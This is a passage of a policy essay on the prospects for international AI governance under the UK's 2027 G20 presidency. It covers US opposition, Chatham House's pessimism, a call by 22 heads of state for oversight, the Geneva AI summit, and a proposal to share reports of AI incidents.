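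The United States is most likely to be the reluctant power. EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) reported in October that the White House opposes global governance of AI. Burnham seems to have adapted his language to this, telling MPs that he was borrowing the word "guardrails" from President Trump. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead but needs support from both the United States and China. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a report by Politico, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" and names tight deadlines and internal disagreements as further obstacles.

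Chatham House (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that coordination is close to impossible at present because the United States and China put national advantage first. It recommends that governments prepare to use the aftermath of a crisis to reach agreement. That advice is sensible, but it applies mainly to rules that the United States and China must accept, whereas Canada and Japan could split the cost of a test next month without consulting either country.

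In September 2026, 22 heads of state and government called for stricter international oversight of highly capable AI (Reich 2026, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). If even half of their governments helped fund a common testing programme, it would have about as many members as the matching example.

Switzerland is not a member of the G20, but it will host the world AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, five months before the British summit. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, called for a process that includes companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026).

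Even Rösti, who wants international rules to be lean, might accept an agreement to warn other governments about serious AI incidents. Passing on the urgent reports that the AI Office already receives would take the EU little effort, and other countries could protect their hospitals and power stations sooner. In return, those countries could each share the incidents they detect, and so contribute without passing a new law on frontier models.
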